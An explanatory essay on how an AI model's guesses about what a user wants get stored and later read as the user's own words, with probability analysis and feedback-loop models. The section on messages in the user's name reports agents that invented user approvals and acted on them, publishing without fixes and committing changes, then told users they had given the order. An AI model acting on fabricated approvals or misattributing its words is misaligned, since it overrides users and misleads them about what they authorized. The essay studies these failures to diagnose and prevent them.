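# When a model's predictions of what the user wants are fed back as the user's own words

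## What it means for a guess to come back as the user's words

AI assistants constantly predict what people want. When a user asks for a report without mentioning its length, format or readers, the assistant guesses them. Most of these guesses serve their purpose and aren't kept. But the software around the assistant copies some of them into a summary, a memory, a draft message or a training record, and a later program reads them as something the user said, chose or approved. They are hard to spot afterwards because the model was trying to predict what the user would say, and a good guess looks just like the user's own words.

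In an invented example, Ruth, who manages a sales team of eleven, asks an assistant to write up the March figures as a report. Her last two reports went to the whole team, so the assistant ends its reply by saying it assumes this one should too. Ruth reads the report, but a phone call interrupts her and she doesn't reply. That night the software condenses the day's conversations into notes, one of which reads "User wants the March report sent to the whole team." On Thursday she tells the assistant to finish whatever is still open on the March report. It finds the note and emails the report to all eleven people. The report includes a colleague's missed target, which Ruth had meant to discuss with him first.

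Every program in this chain did roughly what its makers intended, and the original assumption was sensible. But Ruth never asked for the email, and by Thursday nothing in the system could show that.

### From guess to request in four steps

The process starts when the model makes a guess, which here means any prediction of what the user wants, would say or would choose. Ruth is the assistant's principal, a person or organization whose instructions and wishes the system should serve. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word for both the companies that build products on Claude and the people who use them. It also explains why an assistant has to guess. People have deeper goals behind their requests, and standards they might never think to mention. Someone who wants a bug fixed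 probably wants the program to stay in the same programming language, and an assistant that had to be told this would be tiresome to use. OpenAI gives a similar reason in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its October 2026 announcement of changes to the Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It says models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use judgment where the instructions run out.

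In the second step, software stores the guess or sends it somewhere. While the guess is still in the assistant's reply, Ruth can correct it, and the reply has a label showing that the assistant wrote it. A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A message labeled "user" is a user turn, and the model should follow it unless it conflicts with something of higher rank. Assistant and tool messages have no authority by default. So the model should normally treat "send this to the whole team" as an instruction in a user message but not in an assistant message, even though the words are the same.

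The application, not the model, sets the role of each message. OpenAI defines the user role as covering what end users send, but also as a "catch-all" for other material that the model should receive, so the label has never guaranteed that a human typed the words. Developers may also send any sequence of messages they like, including assistant messages that no assistant produced. In applications built by outside developers, the assistant cannot know whether a separate end user exists, or how its messages relate to what that person sees. An auditor who wants to know where a user turn came from therefore has to look at the code that assembled the conversation rather than ask the model.

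Ordinary data handling can destroy a provenance label, the stored mark that shows who produced a piece of text and whether the user endorsed it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports a case from working software that merged guidelines drawn from earlier tasks. The merging stage rebuilt each guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including a count of how much support the guideline had and a tag, which another team relied on, for how the software had generated it. A second bug counted the same source twice whenever the language model repeated its number during a merge. These were guidelines for agents, not notes about a user's wishes, but the merge would also have dropped a field reading "assistant's assumption". The developers now test that support survives the merge.

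Finally, a later step takes the stored text for the user's word. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give this a precise form. They sort stored claims by what each may justify. An "authorized" claim can support a user's decision or instruction. An "attested" one records what a trusted source asserted without showing what the user intends, and an "unendorsed" one may serve as context but cannot by itself license a protected action. Write $\Pi(\ell^{\star})$ for the uses that a claim's real source permits, and $\widehat{\Pi}(m)$ for the uses that the stored memory $m$ implies. An authority upgrade has happened when

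$$\widehat{\Pi}(m) \nsubseteq \Pi(\ell^{\star}),$$

that is, when the memory implies at least one use that its source did not permit. Imagine a second Ruth who typed "send it to the whole team" on the first day. If her conversation and the real one both end up as the same note, no amount of careful reading on Thursday will tell the two apart.

OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec addresses this last step. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that allows the model to help users think through a choice but forbids it to treat a prediction of their eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade press, models should also keep what a user said separate from what they inferred, and should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference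 unless the user says so. These rules describe intended behavior, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not fully follow them yet. A model also cannot separate a user's statements from inferences if the software merged them before passing them to the model.

### Where the guesses get in

The simplest case is the suggested reply, a ready-made answer that the user can tap instead of typing. If a user named Ruth taps "Yes, send it to everyone", the software may record that sentence as a user turn. Her tap is some evidence of what she wants, but the model wrote the words.

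A guess can also come back as the user's words when a long conversation is shortened. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as email or a file system, can fill that window. Compaction replaces a long conversation with a model-written summary so that work can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which Claude writes the summary on the company's servers and the summary replaces the older turns. Developers can keep the latest turns word for word, and can supply their own instructions for the summary if the standard ones drop something that matters later. OpenAI returns its equivalent as an encrypted item that it does not intend people to read. Truncation, which cuts text without summarizing it, can do similar damage. OpenAI said in 2025 that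 ChatGPT shortened very long conversations in favor of the newest and most relevant material, and that the user might not know which parts the model could still see. Shortening could remove Ruth's original request but keep the assistant's later assumption.

Consolidation turns past conversations into lasting memory entries, like the note in Ruth's case. Zhan and colleagues describe it as rewriting a mix of material from the user, the assistant, tools and the system into reusable facts, preferences, decisions and rules. The resulting entries need not record who said what, even though every line of the input has a speaker.

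The same problem can arise in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and mark the better one. Each mark is called a preference label. The developer trains a reward model on these labels to score new responses, then adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores. A model can do the marking instead of a person. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a small example. The researchers had trained a model that sometimes answered as if it were a character in the user's story. They sampled several responses to each query, had a language model sort them by whether they were in an assistant's voice or a character's, and labeled the assistant-voiced ones as preferred. Further training on these pairs substantially reduced the confusion. Using a model is probably fine for such a narrow check, but "preferred"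 here means only that a model classified the response as assistant-voiced, and a training program will treat that label exactly as it treats a person's choice.

Developers also use simulated users, language models that play the user's part in training or testing. In these conversations, every user message is a guess about what somebody would say.

### Wrong, unauthorized, or self-fulfilling

The harm in Ruth's case could take different forms, and each needs a different remedy. The most obvious possibility is that the assistant guessed wrong, and Ruth wanted the report for herself and her manager. Better prediction would help with that, and so would asking her.

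A guess can also be correct without the user having authorized the action. Suppose Ruth did want the whole team to have the report, but only after she had spoken to her colleague. A test of the assistant's accuracy would score the note as correct, but the decision to send the report was hers, and she had not made it. Zhan and colleagues make the same distinction with a calendar tool, which can establish that a time slot is free but not that the user intends to book it. Improving the model's predictions doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because people check less when a system is usually right.

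A system doesn't need explicit permission for everything, and how much permission a guess needs depends on what the system will do with it. In an example from the new Model Spec, reported by KIberblick, an agent that pays bills automatically should keep doing so, but should ask first if the payee's bank details have changed. Similarly, using a remembered guess to send a report requires more permission than using one to pick the report's font, even if both guesses are equally likely to be true.

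The hardest case is a guess that changes what the person wants. Ruth may have had no view about the report's readers until the assistant supplied one. Fortune (2021) gives the example of shoppers who are unlikely to know how much extra they would pay for a somewhat better-looking toaster until they are in the middle of buying one. They "construct" the preference while deciding, so there is nothing to predict beforehand. If Ruth reads the assistant's assumption and thinks "fine, the whole team", her agreement is real and the assistant may act on it. It would be odd to call that a harm in itself, since a colleague's suggestion works the same way. But her agreement is poor evidence that the assistant had read her correctly, because the assistant helped to produce it. A developer who counts every such "yes" as a successful prediction will overrate the model, especially on questions where people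 had no settled view.

### Five questions for every entry point

An inspector starts with the code, lists every place where text can enter under the user's name or as a record of the user's wishes, and then asks the same questions about each.

| Where it enters | Who wrote it? | From what information? | Did the user see it? | Could the user easily refuse it? | Does its origin stay attached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
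| Suggested reply | A model; the user selected it | The conversation so far | Yes, before sending | Only if typing another answer is about as easy | Only if the software records taps and typing separately |
| Compaction summary | A model | Older turns from all speakers | Only if the application displays it | Not without seeing it first | Only if each claim keeps its speaker |
| Memory entry | Usually a model | Past conversations and tool results | Only if the product shows its memories | Only with a delete or edit control that the user can find | Only if every later merge keeps the source fields |
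| Preference label | A person or a model | The responses and the marking instructions | Rarely; the labeler is usually someone else | No, unless the user did the labeling | Only if the dataset names the kind of labeler |
| Simulated user's message | A model | A written role or task description | No real user took part | No | Only if the logs mark it as simulated |

There is little reason to treat Ruth's note as her own words. A model wrote it based on two old reports and her silence. She may have seen the assumption at the end of a long reply, but she never saw the note. Nobody asked her whether the assumption was right, so she would have had to object unprompted. The note also began with "User wants", which wrongly suggests that the words came from her.

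Adding a few words to the text, such as "user-confirmed", does not fix the last column, because the model that writes the note can write those words too. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which the platform stores provenance as metadata that the writing model cannot alter, and a phrase like "user-confirmed" gives a memory no authority unless the metadata supports it. Each claim that bears on an action also gets no more authority than the least authoritative source supporting it. Under that rule, a note that Ruth asked for a March report and wants the whole team to have it would be split into two claims. The request comes from her message, but the claim about the team comes from the assistant's assumption, so it could not trigger an email on its own.

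How much a note can teach anyone about the user depends on what information its writer had. A model that writes a note using only what it already had adds no new information about Ruth, however confident the note sounds. When enough of the record consists of such notes, it reaches signal collapse, where the record of what the user wants contains little beyond the model's own guesses. This differs from model collapse, the loss of variety when models train on model output, because it can happen without retraining, when a system fills its notes with its own predictions. Suppose the assistant holds forty notes on Ruth's wishes and an auditor can trace only six of them to things she typed. The other thirty-four may all be accurate, but if the model has misjudged her, they are unlikely to expose the mistake, because the same model wrote them.

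## How much a model's own guess is worth as evidence

When Ruth's assistant assumed that the March report should go to the whole team, its only evidence was two old reports and her silence. Suppose it put the probability at 0.70. That night's note repeats the assumption, and the assistant reads the note on Thursday. The assistant's probability should still be 0.70, as a short calculation shows.

### A likelihood ratio of one

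Let $W$ stand for "Ruth wants the report sent to the whole team", $C$ for the context the model worked from, and $G$ for its guess. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief when evidence arrives, is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(W\mid G,C)}{P(\neg W\mid G,C)}=\frac{P(G\mid W,C)}{P(G\mid \neg W,C)}\times\frac{P(W\mid C)}{P(\neg W\mid C)}$$

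The fraction just after the equals sign is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the user wants something than if the user does not. A ratio of 9 multiplies the odds that the user wants it by 9, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The model computed $G$ from $C$. It may also have used some randomness, since language models usually pick each word by a weighted draw, but the draw doesn't depend on what Ruth wants. So once $C$ is fixed, the guess is equally probable whether she wants the report sent or not, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Information theory has a measure for the same thing. Conditional mutual information is the amount by which learning $G$ reduces uncertainty about $W$ for someone who already has $C$:

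$$I(W;G\mid C)=\sum_{w,g,c}P(w,g,c)\,\log\frac{P(w,g\mid c)}{P(w\mid c)\,P(g\mid c)}=0$$

Each logarithm here is the logarithm of 1, which is 0. The result holds for excellent and poor models alike, because the 0.70 already reflects any skill the model has at predicting what Ruth wants.

A real message is different. Suppose that 45 in 100 people who want a report sent to their team would type a message saying so, and that 5 in 100 who don't want it sent would type the same thing, by mistake or before changing their minds. The message then has a likelihood ratio of 45/5 = 9. If the assistant takes its own note for such a message, this happens:

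| What the assistant has read | Odds it computes | Belief it reaches | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two old reports | 2.33 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The note | 21 | 0.955 | 0.70 |
| The same guess again, in a summary | 189 | 0.995 | 0.70 |

In a thousand cases like Ruth's, the assistant would be wrong about 300 times, but its own estimate after the second reading would be about five.

Real messages can be double-counted too. If Ruth did type "send it to the whole team" and a summary repeats her, the right belief after reading both is 0.955. A program that counts the summary as a second message reaches 0.995. The double-counting bug in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* was of this kind.

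The result depends on the reader already having the context that produced the guess. Thursday's program may not have the old reports. If it doesn't, the note is informative because it passes on some of what they contained, though it can never carry more information than they did ($I(W;G)\le I(W;C)$). If the program knows nothing else, and things the assistant rates at 70% turn out true about 70% of the time, the program should adopt 0.70 and go no higher. A note from a program that had seen something extra, such as Ruth's calendar, would be real evidence to a program that hadn't.

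Bayes' rule also assumes a reader who has already drawn every conclusion the context supports, and no actual model has done that. If one model spends an hour going through three years of Ruth's reports, its note may well improve the beliefs of a later model that would only have skimmed them. The note saves the later model from repeating that work, but it adds no evidence about Ruth beyond what is in the reports.

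### Why it matters who wrote the sentence

A model can make the same mistake within one conversation, when it reads back its own output. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns by watching. If the model sees the expert open box 1, it can infer that the prize is there. Then the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, although the correct probability is still one half.

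Their remedy is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, something imposed on the process from outside. Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ for an action that the model chose without knowing it. Then

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=P(\theta),$$

which is the likelihood ratio of 1 again. The model can still learn from what happens after its action. It can look in the box, and an assistant can read Ruth's reply, though a quick tap on a suggested answer may reveal much less than a typed one.

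Their second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the model took its own choices for the expert's, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three twenty-round runs they print. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the probabilities explain why the error persists. When the model mistakes its own choice for the expert's, it multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is the best, rather than any particular other one, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then doesn't pay out, the model multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. So a model that picks a machine and wins nothing still doubles its odds that the machine is the best.

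A user's corrections can lose most of their effect in the same way. Suppose the assistant has misread its note twice. Ruth then objects, and her objection has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. The assistant's belief falls only to 0.955. If it had never counted the note, her objection would have lowered its belief from 0.70 to 0.21.

For language models, Ortega and colleagues say that text the model generates should count as an intervention and text the user supplies as an observation. They expect this distinction to make little difference when the user's own words are clear, and potentially a large one when they are ambiguous. Training may help: *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes an efficient approach in which a model first learns the structure of a task from recorded behavior, then unlearns the delusion of treating its own output as evidence through further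 training on the right distribution. But a model can discount only text that it can recognize as its own, and software that files a guess as a user turn labels it as the user's words.

Formal work on machines that learn what people want runs into this problem too, since it usually starts from human behavior. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* is the original name for what later work calls an assistance game. As *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ describing what the human wants. Only the human observes $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability $b(\theta)$ for each possibility, and when it sees the human take action $a^H$ in situation $s$, it updates:

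$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\;\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta)\;b(\theta)$$

Here $\pi^H$ is the human's policy, the probability of each action for a person with goals $\theta$. In the fuller version, the policy may also depend on the robot's current beliefs, since a person might act to teach the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that the robot's update depends on this whole policy, not just on the action it saw. If Ruth approved every draft regardless of what she thought of it, the robot would learn nothing from her approval of this one.

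The update assumes that $a^H$ came from $\pi^H$, meaning from someone who knew $\theta$ and acted on it. When the assistant writes the user turn, the "human action" comes from a different distribution, $q(a\mid s,b)$, which depends on the situation and the assistant's beliefs but not on $\theta$. The correct update then multiplies the probability of every $\theta$ by the same number, which leaves the beliefs unchanged. An assistant that keeps using $\pi^H$ will instead shift its beliefs toward whatever goals would best explain its own sentence. This can happen even when the assistant's reward is identical to the human's, so better goals would not fix the problem, and the assistant needs information about who wrote the text.

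Often a system has only partial knowledge of that. Suppose a share $m$ of the user turns at some point in a product come from the model, nothing marks which ones, and the model writes "send it to the whole team" in 70% of them. Using the earlier figures for real users, the likelihood ratio of an unmarked message is

$$\frac{0.45\,(1-m)+0.70\,m}{0.05\,(1-m)+0.70\,m}.$$

With no machine-written turns, the likelihood ratio is 9. It drops to 4.1 if the model writes one turn in ten, and to 1.5 if it writes half, which would raise the assistant's probability that the user wants the report sent from 0.70 to only 0.78. Even a small share of guesses lowers the ratio a lot because the model writes the sentence far more often than people who don't want the report sent do. This hurts users who did type the message, since the system can no longer give their words full weight.

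### What a chain of notes turns into

So far the guess has been fed back once or twice. Memory software can run for months, reading old notes, drawing inferences from them, writing new notes and discarding the old ones. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes a chain with the same structure to understand how languages change. Each learner hears sentences from the previous learner, works out which language they came from, and produces sentences for the next one.

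In the basic case, all the learners use Bayes' rule and share a prior, the belief they hold before seeing any evidence. Each one samples from its beliefs, so that a hypothesis with probability 0.3 gets picked three times in ten. Under these conditions the chain converges to the prior, and whatever the first learner heard eventually stops mattering. To see why, suppose the hypotheses $h$ at one step already follow the prior. The learner produces data $d$, and the next learner samples a hypothesis $h'$:

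$$\sum_d P(h'\mid d)\sum_h P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=\sum_d P(h'\mid d)\,P(d)=P(h')$$

If one hypothesis in the chain is distributed according to the prior, the next one is too. As long as the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't cycle, its distribution approaches the prior from every starting point.

This applies to a version of Ruth's case in which she told the assistant to keep her reports private. The assistant's prior probability that a manager wants a report to go to the whole team is 0.70. Every night it samples a view from its beliefs and writes a note that matches the view nine times in ten, and the next night it has only that note. The probability that the assistant's view is still "private" is 0.72 after one rewrite, 0.45 after three, and 0.30 after ten, the same as if she had never said anything. More detailed notes would slow the drift, since its speed depends on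 how much information passes between learners, but in this mathematical model they wouldn't change the final probability.

When learners pick the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling, the chain no longer mirrors the prior and can exaggerate it. The model's prior odds for "whole team" are 2.33, so a note with a likelihood ratio below 2.33 for "private" can never change its choice. With notes that weak, the model chooses "whole team" in the first rewrite and every later one, which turns a 70% lean into a unanimous record. The example's stronger notes have a ratio of 9, so the model always follows the latest one. Ruth's instruction then lasts longer (the probability of "private" is 0.76 after three rewrites), but copying errors still lower that probability until the two readings are equally likely.

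Language models don't fit either description neatly. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether they sample or decide deterministically, which matters because the convergence result assumes sampling. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to find a model's prior, but cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Still, the tendency to drift toward the prior seems to hold more widely than the theorem. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work finding similar dynamics in learners that do not use Bayes' rule. It also describes an experiment in which people learned relationships between two quantities from one another and converged on rising straight lines within one to four generations, whatever the first person had seen. A self-rewriting memory will therefore probably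 drift toward the model's habits, though not necessarily to the exact prior.

Ruth's influence on the chain disappears because she speaks only at the beginning. If the outside world influences what every learner sees, the chain settles on a result that reflects both the world and the prior.

### How much fresh input a loop needs

A simple model gives an idea of how much is enough. Suppose the system keeps an estimate of the share of her reports that Ruth would want the whole team to see, and the truth is 0.50. Let $e_t$ be the error after round $t$. Each round the software rebuilds the estimate from a mixture. A share $a$ comes fresh from Ruth and is right on average. The rest comes from the model, which repeats its last estimate with a bias $b$ added. Then

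$$e_{t+1}=(1-a)(e_t+b),\qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad e^{*}=\frac{(1-a)\,b}{a}.$$

When $b=0.02$, a test of any single round might well miss the lean. If a tenth of the input is fresh, the error settles at 0.18 and the system estimates that Ruth wants 68% of her reports shared. If half the input is fresh, the error settles at 0.02. With no fresh input, the error grows by 0.02 every round until the estimate reaches its limit.

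The error also builds slowly. At $a=0.1$ it takes about seven rounds to get halfway to its final level, and after ten it has reached only 0.12, so an early audit would underestimate it. The formula assumes that fresh input is independent of the model's guesses. If half of what Ruth supplies echoes a guess she has just read, then $a$ is 0.05, not 0.1, and the error settles at 0.38.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) ran a comparable loop with an image classifier. The dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures over 90 rounds, with the model supplying either 50% or 80% of the new labels. The model's tendency to label pictures as dogs grew stronger in both cases, and faster when it supplied 80%. Its average accuracy still rose, by 2.4% and 1.6%, because it had more data to learn from, so a team tracking only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

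Most of the theory on such loops concerns generative models that train on their own output. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues found that a model can drift steadily from the original data and lose its rare cases if each generation trains only on output from the one before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that the damage stays bounded if developers keep the old data and add the generated data to it. Researchers call the first setup "replace" and the second "accumulate". A memory system that rewrites its notes and deletes the conversations behind them is a "replace" setup.

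Later work has made both results more precise. For linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships, *Context Collapse* (2026) proved that replacing data makes the error diverge and that accumulating data prevents collapse, both with probability one. The earlier guarantee covered only the average case. However, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation works only under certain regularity conditions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports an argument that accumulation only delays collapse, as well as 2025 error bounds that require a non-negligible share of real data.

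The closest match to a mislabeled user record comes from Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, because in their setup nobody can tell real samples from generated ones. A program repeatedly estimates the center and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from everything it has collected. In round $t$ it adds $n_t$ samples, of which a share $r_t$ is real, and this brings the total to $N_{t+1}$. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if

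$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}}=\infty.$$

Each term is the weight of that round's fresh real data in the whole pool. Any fixed share of real data satisfies the condition, however small, and so does a share that shrinks slowly enough. With equal batches, a share that falls like $1/\log t$ satisfies it, but one that falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$ shrinks too fast. The estimate of the center converges at the best possible rate while generated samples make up less than half of each batch. Beyond that, convergence becomes arbitrarily slow as the generated share grows.

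This is encouraging, but the generated samples in their model don't push the center in any particular direction, while Ruth's assistant is biased. If every generated item carries a bias $b$, a short calculation shows that the accumulated pool ends up at the same error as before, $(1-a)b/a$. Keeping the old data only changes how long it takes to get there. The distance to the final value shrinks like $t^{-a}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many records at $a=0.1$ and four times as many at $a=0.5$. That delay may matter a great deal in practice, since few users will ever produce a thousand times their present history. Unfortunately, an error that is already in the pool will fade just as slowly.

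### When a prediction serves people better than their words

Someone might object that people often say things they don't quite mean. If a model knows Ruth well, its prediction may be a better guide to what she would endorse than a sentence she typed in a hurry, so why should the sentence count for more?

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec partly agrees. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should grasp what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. OpenAI treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, which leaves room for other evidence to outweigh them. Suppose Ruth types "send it to everyone" in a thread where "everyone" would include a client. Before her message, the assistant estimates from everything it knows about her that there is a 2% chance she wants the client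 to see missed targets. Her message, with its likelihood ratio of 9, raises that to 16%, so the assistant should ask before it sends anything.

The Spec also limits how a model may use its guesses. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. If it expects the user to regret a request on reflection, it should check with them. It may use their history to adapt, but not to override the details of their current request. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. The difficult question here is how sure the model must be before it acts without asking.

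A guess can help the assistant decide whether to ask first, as long as it keeps track of how uncertain the guess is. Suppose interrupting Ruth with a question does 0.2 units of harm, and emailing the report to people who shouldn't have it does 20. If the assistant is 70% sure she wants the report emailed, sending it without asking has an expected harm of 0.30 × 20 = 6, so it should ask. If it is 70% sure which font she likes, and a wrong font does 0.5 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.15, so it should just pick the font. Now suppose it twice misreads its own note about the email as Ruth's words. Its belief that she wants the report emailed rises to 0.995, though she has done nothing in the meantime. The expected harm then appears to be about 0.1, so it sends the report without asking.

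The same argument applies when the guess is much better. If the assistant is right 99% of the time about some kind of request, and may take the action unasked, it can act on that probability. Recording the guess as Ruth's words would add nothing to that decision. It would also make the 99% harder to check, because the developer can measure the assistant's accuracy only against what Ruth herself said.

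Storing the number alone isn't quite enough either, because a later program that has the old reports and also reads "70% likely" might count the two as separate evidence. A safer note would be "Assistant's estimate: 0.70, based on the January and February reports. Ruth has not replied." A program that already has those reports can then detect that the estimate adds no new evidence.

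## Messages in the user's name that the user did not write

Ruth's assistant turned a guess into a request over a night of note-taking, but the same thing can happen in seconds within one conversation. *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two such cases. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Gareth Dwyer, a programmer, was running it with the permission prompts switched off, and asked it to preview an article and list the five worst typos or errors in the draft. It found five, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy" and published the article without correcting them. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, it answered "Ha, no that was your message!" and fixed the typos.

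In the second case, Claude had found only some of the cheap flights Dwyer wanted. It asked whether to search again for the missing routes, then invented a believable reply from Dwyer, saying that this was enough, thanks, and that "I" would check the rest by hand.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), a follow-up published that April, adds cases from other people. Claude asked one user "Shall I commit this progress?", meaning save the changes to the project's version history, and took its own question as the user's approval. In another conversation, it wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a machine with an expensive AI chip, and then insisted that the user had given the order.

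Many readers told Dwyer not to give an agent so much access. Dwyer thinks this misses the point, and that seems mostly right. Tighter access limits the damage, but a program that checks the conversation for the user's approval will also accept an invented approval.

### The software, the model or the context limit

Dwyer first blamed the harness, the software that assembles each request to the model and runs the tools. On this theory, the harness had mislabeled some of the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why Claude so confidently attributed them to Dwyer. But that confidence is weak evidence, because the model has no record of who typed what apart from the conversation itself. It could give the same answer whether the labels were wrong or it had misread correct ones.

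The model could also have lost track of the speakers by itself. Language models learn by predicting text, and in ordinary text an answer usually follows a question like "Want me to commit this?" Chat models learn to stop at the end of their own turn, but a model that fails to stop will predict the user's reply. If it then acts on that reply, it is treating its own guess as an observation, the error that Ortega and colleagues described. Young reported something like this on the forum LessWrong, after using Claude Code to check on long training runs in a loop. Between checks, it would write itself a message starting with "Human:". Sometimes it told itself to change how it monitored the runs, and then made the change. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by the style of the text than by its role label.

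Someone who replied to Young posted a more detailed case. Claude had asked whether to commit some work and update a file of standing instructions. Immediately after a notice that a background agent had finished, the reply "Yes, please commit" appeared, with a further instruction about what to put in the file. The user interrupted and said they hadn't typed that. In the posted transcript, the invented reply has the same bullet as Claude's messages, while the user's real messages have a different symbol. The display code therefore apparently had the reply labeled as Claude's, which counts somewhat against the mislabeling theory, at least for this case.

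The third suggestion, which Dwyer added after hearing from readers, is that the fault appears as a conversation approaches its context limit. Readers had also seen similar behavior in other products, including ChatGPT's website, so a bug found only in Claude Code can't explain every case. A link with conversation length wouldn't establish the cause, because long conversations might make the model more error-prone or trigger software that runs only when space is short, such as compaction, which can itself misstate what the user approved.

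Developers' records show that the software and the model can both cause such messages. The clearest example is a support thread for the code editor Cursor, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. In May 2026, Cursor's agent offered a user options A, B and C. A message in Chinese meaning "I choose B" then appeared with a date and time, and the agent acted on it, although the user had sent nothing. Cursor's staff confirmed two known bugs. The program on the user's computer was telling the model to continue an interrupted response when the response had already finished. The model was also repeating the tags that Cursor puts around user messages, and Cursor didn't convert these to plain text, so the output could look like a real message. Staff later said that newer versions had made the false "continue" messages much less common, but that they were still tracking the fake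 user messages.

Anthropic has fixed related faults in Claude Code. Before a June 2026 release, the program treated messages from scheduled tasks and from other programs as keyboard input. Anthropic reclassified these messages as notifications, so they can no longer approve a pending action in "auto mode", where a classifier checks the agent's actions. Anthropic also fixed the reverse error, in which messages that a user had typed to a sub-agent were "misattributed to the parent AI", according to its *Changelog* (2026). In July, it added to notices about background tasks an explicit statement that no human input had occurred, to stop the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals".

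None of these entries mentions Dwyer's cases, but the July change closely fits the "please commit" case, where the invented reply followed a notice of this kind. Most likely, both the software and the model contributed: the model had asked a question, the software delivered a notice where an answer would normally come, and the model supplied the answer. There is much less evidence to explain the typo case.

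To tell the explanations apart, an investigator needs the exact request the software sent to the model just after the invented words appeared, including each message's role. Screenshots show only how the interface displayed the words.

| Explanation | Where the invented words appear in the request | What replaying the request should show |
|---|---|---|
| The software mislabels text | In a user message | The fault disappears when the tester corrects the label |
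| The model loses track of speakers | In an assistant message | The model still sometimes treats the words as the user's |
| The context limit contributes | In either | The fault becomes more common as the tester adds unrelated earlier text |

The third test has to compare rates per turn, because a long conversation has more turns in which something can go wrong. It may also need many replays. If the fault occurs once in 1,000 replays, a tester needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

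A software bug could still explain the fault, even though Dwyer saw it several times in one day and then not again for months. Anthropic's engineering account describes a different bug, which kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. That bug got past human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

### Speech recognition that adds words

Voice input always puts a second model, a speech recognizer, between the user and the assistant. The recognizer predicts the most likely words from the audio, and the application may clean up the wording before putting it in a user turn. The assistant then reads the result as if the user had typed it. When the audio is unclear, the recognizer may fill in words that people often say.

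How often this happens depends heavily on the audio. *Grounded in Sound* (2026) measured inserted words in recordings of meetings. Its figures imply about 2 insertions per 100 words with headset microphones and nearly 6 with a single distant microphone, before the researchers trained the model to insert fewer. Many of these would be small slips. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for words with no counterpart in the sound. They chose 3,611 clips from company earnings calls on which seven recognizers disagreed most, and paid annotators to listen to them. Between 21.4% and 43.8% of the transcripts contained invented words, depending on the recognizer. Rates this high should not be expected in ordinary use, because the clips were chosen to be hard. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) found far lower rates on standard benchmarks, at most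 0.014% of English samples, though up to 1.8% where speakers mixed languages.

The words the recognizers invent matter as much as how often they invent them, because they include words people use to approve things. On average, ten phrases made up 55% of what a recognizer invented in the earnings-call clips, and the most common across all seven recognizers included "okay", "yeah", "yes" and "thank you".

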